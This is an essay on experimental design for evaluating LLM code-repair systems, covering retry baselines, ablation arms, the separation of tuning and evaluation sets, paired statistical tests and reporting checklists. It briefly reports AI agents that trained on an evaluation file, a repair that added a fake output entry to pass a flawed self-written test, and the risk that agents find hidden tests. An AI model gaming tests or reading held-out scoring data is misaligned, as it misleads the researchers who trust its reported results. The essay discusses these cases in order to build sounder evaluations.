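The ablations are reasonable evidence that the masked check makes the loop more effective, but they don't measure how much of the loop's 8.4-point gain plain retrying would have achieved. For DeepSeek-v3.2 on APPS, the loop raised the score from 73.00 to 81.67 percent, but the evidence doesn't support attributing all 8.67 points to requirement alignment.

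## Which controls separate a method's effect from the evaluation's?

A new study can run five versions of its system, called arms, on the same tasks. This provides the retry baseline that the REA-Coder experiments lacked and also measures the effect of feedback.

### Five arms and what their differences measure

The scores below are invented. The last four come from the earlier two-by-two example.

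| Arm | Maximum programs | What the model gets after a public-test failure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | Nothing, because the system submits the program | 40% |
| Retries | 10 | The original prompt | 50% |
| Method | 10 | The method's prompt, without test results | 60% |
| Feedback | 10 | The failed program and its test results | 65% |
| Method and feedback | 10 | The method's prompt, with the failed program and its test results | 66% |

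Each question about the system then has its own subtraction.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much do extra attempts add? | 50 − 40 | 10 points |
| How much does the method add without feedback? | 60 − 50 | 10 points |
| How much does feedback add without the method? | 65 − 50 | 15 points |
| How much does the method add to feedback? | 66 − 65 | 1 point |
| Do the method and feedback overlap? | (66 − 65) − (60 − 50) | −9 points, so they do |

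A paper that compared the full system only with a single attempt would report a 26-point gain, most of which would not come from the method.

The subtractions work only if the arms match in everything else, including the model, the sampling settings, the public tests, the limit on programs and the rule for what to submit when no program passes. Even then, the model in the feedback arm sees both its failed program and the test results, while the model in the retry arm sees neither. Verma separated these effects by testing each alone against blind retries with an equal budget.

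Prompt format can have a large effect on scores. In *Revision or Re-Solving?*, Ning, Li and Yu (2026) studied systems in which a weaker model writes a draft and a stronger one revises it. They also had the stronger model answer alone, and had it "revise" an empty code stub using the same revision prompt. On LiveCodeBench, revising the stub beat answering alone by 25.9 points with one pair of models and 42.9 with the other. Revising real drafts did worse than revising the stub. They suggest that a code-shaped placeholder prompts the model to fill in the input handling and produce a complete program. Without the stub, a reader could easily have attributed a gain from the format to the weaker model's ideas. The programs were scored on public tests, so the gains may be different on hidden ones.

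*FLARE* (2026) tests a method that predicts which line of a program is at fault. With its larger search budget on LiveCodeBench, repair solved 58.29 percent of problems with test results alone, 55.43 percent with the predicted line alone and 65.14 percent with both. Each kind of information therefore helps when the other is present, but the ablation has no arm that retries with neither, so it can't show whether they overlap. If plain retries solved 45 percent, the predicted line would add 10.4 points by itself but only 6.9 on top of test results, so the two would overlap. If plain retries solved 52 percent, the predicted line would add only 3.4 points by itself, so the two would reinforce each other.

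### Keeping guidance, tuning and scoring apart

Besides separate public and hidden tests for each task, the team needs two sets of tasks. It uses a development set to choose prompts, temperatures and round limits, then freezes the system and runs it on the evaluation set.

Tuning on the evaluation tasks inflates the score even if the system never sees a hidden test. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good prompts, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured between runs. The best of the 20 will look about 2.8 points better than it is. The retry arm should get similar tuning on the development set, or the comparison will partly measure the difference in tuning effort.

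Related tasks belong on the same side of the split between tuning and evaluation. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* uses a benchmark that repeats many scenarios in several programming languages. The paper keeps all versions of a scenario together, with 71 tasks for tuning prompts and 48 for evaluation. Otherwise, a prompt could be tuned on the Python version of a task and evaluated on the C version, which could inflate its score.

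The evaluator should run the hidden tests once on the submitted program, after the system has finished. They should run where the system can't access them, because an agent that can open files might find them. After the experiment, the evaluator can also score discarded programs to see whether the loop abandoned any correct ones, as long as the results don't affect what the system submits.

Hiding the scoring data doesn't reveal every broken rule. In the flight-delay experiment, the agents that trained on the evaluation file also did very well on the hidden data, because both came from the same year. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found these cases by tracing how every submitted program used the labels and then reading the suspicious code.

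Separation also can't fix weak hidden tests. If the tests miss an error, programs that contain it pass in every arm, and a method that produces more of those programs will look better than it is. Baltes and colleagues cite a survey by Cao and colleagues of 572 code benchmarks, which found that 84.2 percent were built without considering test coverage when constructing the tests.

The same survey found that 82.5 percent had not addressed contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks in a model's training data. All five arms use the same model, but contamination may affect them differently. A model that has memorised a task's solution may solve it on the first attempt, leaving nothing for the method to improve. On another task, it may reproduce the memorised solution only after several retries. The simplest remedy is to use tasks newer than the training data. Baltes and colleagues also suggest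 private benchmarks and newly synthesised tasks.

### LLMLOOP's missing retry arm

*LLMLOOP* (Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) tests a repair system for Java on the 164 problems of HumanEval-X, using GPT-4o-mini. The system first fixes compilation errors, then failures on the benchmark's example tests, then issues that a code checker finds without running the program. Finally, it generates its own tests and uses those too. The score comes from a separate set of validation tests that the system never sees.

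Average Pass@1 over ten runs rose from 71.65 percent for a single call to 80.85 percent for the full system. Fixing compilation errors added 4.8 points, the example tests added 3.1, and the later stages together added 1.3. The total gain of about 15 problems is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard deviation between runs was about one problem for the baseline and three for the full system.

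The baseline's Pass@10 also seems to rule out extra attempts as an explanation for LLMLOOP's gain. The baseline solved only 76.22 percent of the problems even when any correct program from ten single calls counted, while LLMLOOP solved more with one submission.

However, LLMLOOP starts at temperature 0 by default, and the paper doesn't mention a different setting for the baseline. If the baseline also ran at 0, its ten programs for each problem were probably near copies, which would explain why nine more calls added only 4.6 points. LLMLOOP raises the temperature when errors persist, so its retries are more varied. A fair retry control would draw new programs on the same temperature schedule until one compiled and passed the example tests. Comparing the full system's Pass@10 of 90.24 percent with the baseline's is also unfair, because each of the system's ten runs could contain many attempts,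 while the baseline had only ten single programs.

### When a system's own tests are wrong

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* separates guidance from scoring even when the model writes the tests that guide it. Its system, SecGent, retrieves descriptions of security weaknesses relevant to the task. The model uses these and the task description to write one functional test and one security test. SecGent then freezes both tests, generates a program and allows up to two repairs. It keeps a repair only if the new program passes a test that the old one failed and still passes everything the old one passed.

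CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks in five languages, scores the final program with its own tests. A program succeeds only if it is both functional and secure. The study sampled five programs per task from each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, or 2,975 in total.

SecGent kept 291 repairs, all of which improved results on its own tests. On CWEval, 71 of them turned a failing program into a passing one and 11 did the reverse. The net gain was 60 programs, or 2.0 percentage points. Scoring with SecGent's own tests would have counted the 11 broken programs as improvements.

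One of them was a program that lists the contents of a directory. SecGent's functional test wrongly required the directory's own name to appear in the list. The original program was correct, but the repair added a fake entry to pass the test.

The study also compares results with and without repair, starting from the same programs. Repair raised success from 72.3 to 77.1 percent with Gemma 4 and from 89.4 to 92.1 percent with Sonnet 5.5. But repair also gave the model up to two more attempts, and the study has no comparison in which the model retries without feedback. The team could add one without generating new programs, because it already has five initial programs for each task and a fixed pair of tests that applies to all five. It could simulate retries by moving to the next stored program whenever one fails the tests.

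Most of SecGent's advantage over other systems doesn't depend on repair. Across the four open models, SecGent averaged 71.6 percent and the strongest baseline 61.9 percent. The paper reports this 9.7-point difference as a relative gain of 15.5 percent. Repair contributed about 2 of the 9.7 points. The rest came from SecGent's retrieval and prompts, before any test had run.

### Counting fixed and broken tasks

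When two arms attempt the same tasks, the tasks on which they agree contain no information about which is better. Suppose the method and the retry baseline give these results on 165 tasks:

| | Baseline solves | Baseline fails |
|---|---|---|
| Method solves | 90 | 20 |
| Method fails | 9 | 46 |

The method fixes 20 tasks and breaks 9, for a net gain of 11 tasks, or 6.7 points. McNemar's test asks how surprising this split would be if the arms were equally good. Each of the 29 tasks on which they disagree would then be equally likely to favor either arm, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 9 in either direction:

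$$p = 2\sum_{i=20}^{29}\binom{29}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{29} \approx 0.06$$

This result is suggestive but not significant at the usual 5 percent level. An approximate 95 percent interval for the gain is about 0 to 13 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different tasks would give a p-value of about 0.2, so pairing the scores by task makes the comparison much more sensitive.

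A net gain of 11 tasks can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many tasks the method fixed and how many it broke. If it fixed 11 and broke none, p would be about 0.001, but if it fixed 60 and broke 49, p would be about 0.34. The two Pass@1 scores alone don't distinguish these cases. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 8 fixes and 1 break on 20 tasks, which gives a p-value of about 0.04 despite the small sample.

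If the true rates matched the 165-task example, a study would need about 52 disagreements, or roughly 300 tasks, for an 80 percent chance of a significant result. The team should do this calculation and choose its main comparison before the experiment. Five arms allow ten pairwise comparisons, and if the team tests them all, some will probably look significant by luck. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of LLMs as evaluators, reports seven McNemar tests without correcting for their number. If none of seven independent differences were real, there would be a 30 percent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

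A p-value can't remove a confound. If the method had ten attempts and the baseline had one, a p-value of 0.001 would be good evidence that the difference wasn't luck, but it wouldn't show whether the method or the nine extra attempts caused it.

### Repeated runs of the same tasks

If the team runs each arm ten times on the 165 tasks, it would be wrong to put all 1,650 pairs of results into McNemar's test. A task that the method always solves and the baseline never solves would count as ten independent pieces of evidence, though it is only one task. If every rerun repeated the first result, the 20-to-9 split would become 200 to 90, and the p-value would fall from 0.06 to less than one in a million.

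It is better to calculate the share of runs in which each arm solves a task, then take the difference for each task. If the method solves a task in eight runs of ten and the baseline in five, that task contributes 0.3. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, recommends a paired bootstrap for the confidence interval. The evaluator draws 165 tasks at random from the original 165, allowing repeats and keeping both arms' results for each task together, and calculates the average difference. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the result depends on the particular tasks. *Judging the Judges* uses another suitable technique, mixed-effects logistic regression, which accounts for the tendency of results on the same item to be alike.

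A confidence interval can omit data noise, the error that comes from using one particular set of tasks. Ortin's case study compares two models on HumanEval and gives a difference of 10.97 points, with a 95 percent interval from 10.33 to 11.60. Ortin computed the interval by resampling complete runs on the same 164 problems, so it does not include data noise.

Ortin also suggests that evaluators complete a minimum number of runs, then continue until the interval is narrow enough or the token budget runs out. In the case study, one model reached an interval one point wide after the minimum of 30 runs, while the other needed 67. Stopping when the interval is narrow is much safer than stopping when p falls below 0.05, because repeated significance checks raise the risk of a false positive.

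### What a paper should report

The example entries in this table describe an imaginary system that gets no feedback.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Tests visible at each step | One example in the prompt; three public tests for stopping; none in feedback; hidden tests for scoring only |
| Stopping rule | First program to pass all public tests, or ten programs |
| Rounds | Number of tasks that stop after each round, and how many of those are correct |
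| Programs generated | Average of 2.8 per task, for both the method and the retries |
| Tokens | Input and output tokens for each arm, with tuning listed separately |
| Public pass rate | 88% |
| Hidden pass rate | 67%, compared with 60% for retries |
| Tasks fixed and broken | 20 fixed and 9 broken, compared with retries |

The public and hidden pass rates are most useful together. Here, if every correct program passes the public tests, about 76 percent of the programs that pass them are correct. For a loop that revises programs, the paper should also report the number of correct first drafts that later rounds broke.

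The general guidelines by Baltes and colleagues, last revised in June 2026, cover part of this list. They require authors to report the exact model version, its configuration and the date of the study, and to justify their benchmarks and metrics. They recommend repeating experiments, justifying the number of repetitions and using suitable statistical tests, such as McNemar's for pass-or-fail results. The checklist has no specific item for a retry baseline or for the tests visible at each step, but it does recommend publishing agents' complete traces, from which a reader could often work out what the system saw.

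Ortin's minimum standard includes the test suite, the number of runs, the tokens used and a "stopping criterion". This criterion is the rule for ending the evaluator's repeated runs, so a paper could satisfy that item without explaining when its refinement loop stops.

Researchers often omit even basic details. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) examined 286 papers published at three leading conferences since 2022. Only 16.4 percent gave the exact model version, although 82 percent of surveyed reviewers called it essential. Most other essential items appeared in 51 to 66 percent of papers. Reporting had improved slightly over time, and many of the papers date from mid-2024 or earlier, so current practice may be better. The review didn't check whether papers described test access or stopping rules.

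*LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) found better reporting of model versions in a different group of papers, those that use LLMs to help with research. These papers consistently reported the version, but they gave experiment dates and included open-model baselines much less often.

These omissions make results hard to check. Baltes and colleagues describe an attempt by Angermeir and colleagues to reproduce studies from two 2024 conferences. Of 18 papers that used OpenAI models and supplied code or data, five were complete enough to run, and Angermeir and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of any of those five.

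A few studies now report how well they follow the guidelines. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) goes through the requirements that apply to it and reports meeting two recommendations only in part.

### Which arms to keep when money is short

Running five arms can take less than five times the compute of running one. The first program in the retry arm is also the single attempt, so the single-attempt arm needs no extra generation. The feedback arm can start from the same first programs. Because blind retries don't depend on one another, the team can store ten programs per task and replay the stopping rule with any limit up to ten.

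Agents use many more tokens. The 60,000 runs by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion, or about 426,000 per run. Detecting a 2-point gain on the 500 tasks takes nine runs per agent, so five arms would use about 9.6 billion tokens, even if every arm made only one attempt per task. Two runs per agent are enough to detect a 5-point gain, and two arms would then use about 0.9 billion.

The essential arms therefore depend on the claim the team wants to make. For a method meant for people who can't run the code, the essential comparison is between the method and plain retries. For a method meant for a coding agent that reads test results, it is between feedback alone and the method with feedback. Each comparison isolates the method's effect in the setting where people would use it. The other arms show where the rest of the gain came from and whether the method would work in a different setting.

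When a control is too expensive to run on every model, leaving out a more expensive model is often better than dropping the control. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* compared SecGent with automatic prompt optimisers only on its four open models, because tuning the optimisers for Sonnet 5.5 would have cost too much. The result therefore applies less widely, but the comparison is complete for those four models. Where more tasks are available, running each task once usually gives a more precise estimate than running half as many twice, because adding tasks reduces the noise from variation both between tasks and between runs.

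Kapoor and colleagues argue that someone choosing a system to use should compare costs in dollars, while researchers comparing models can control for computation, which doesn't change when a provider cuts its prices. The total should also include the cost of tuning. In one of their question-answering experiments, extra tuning made each task cheaper to run, but the savings covered the cost of the tuning only after about 1,350 tasks.
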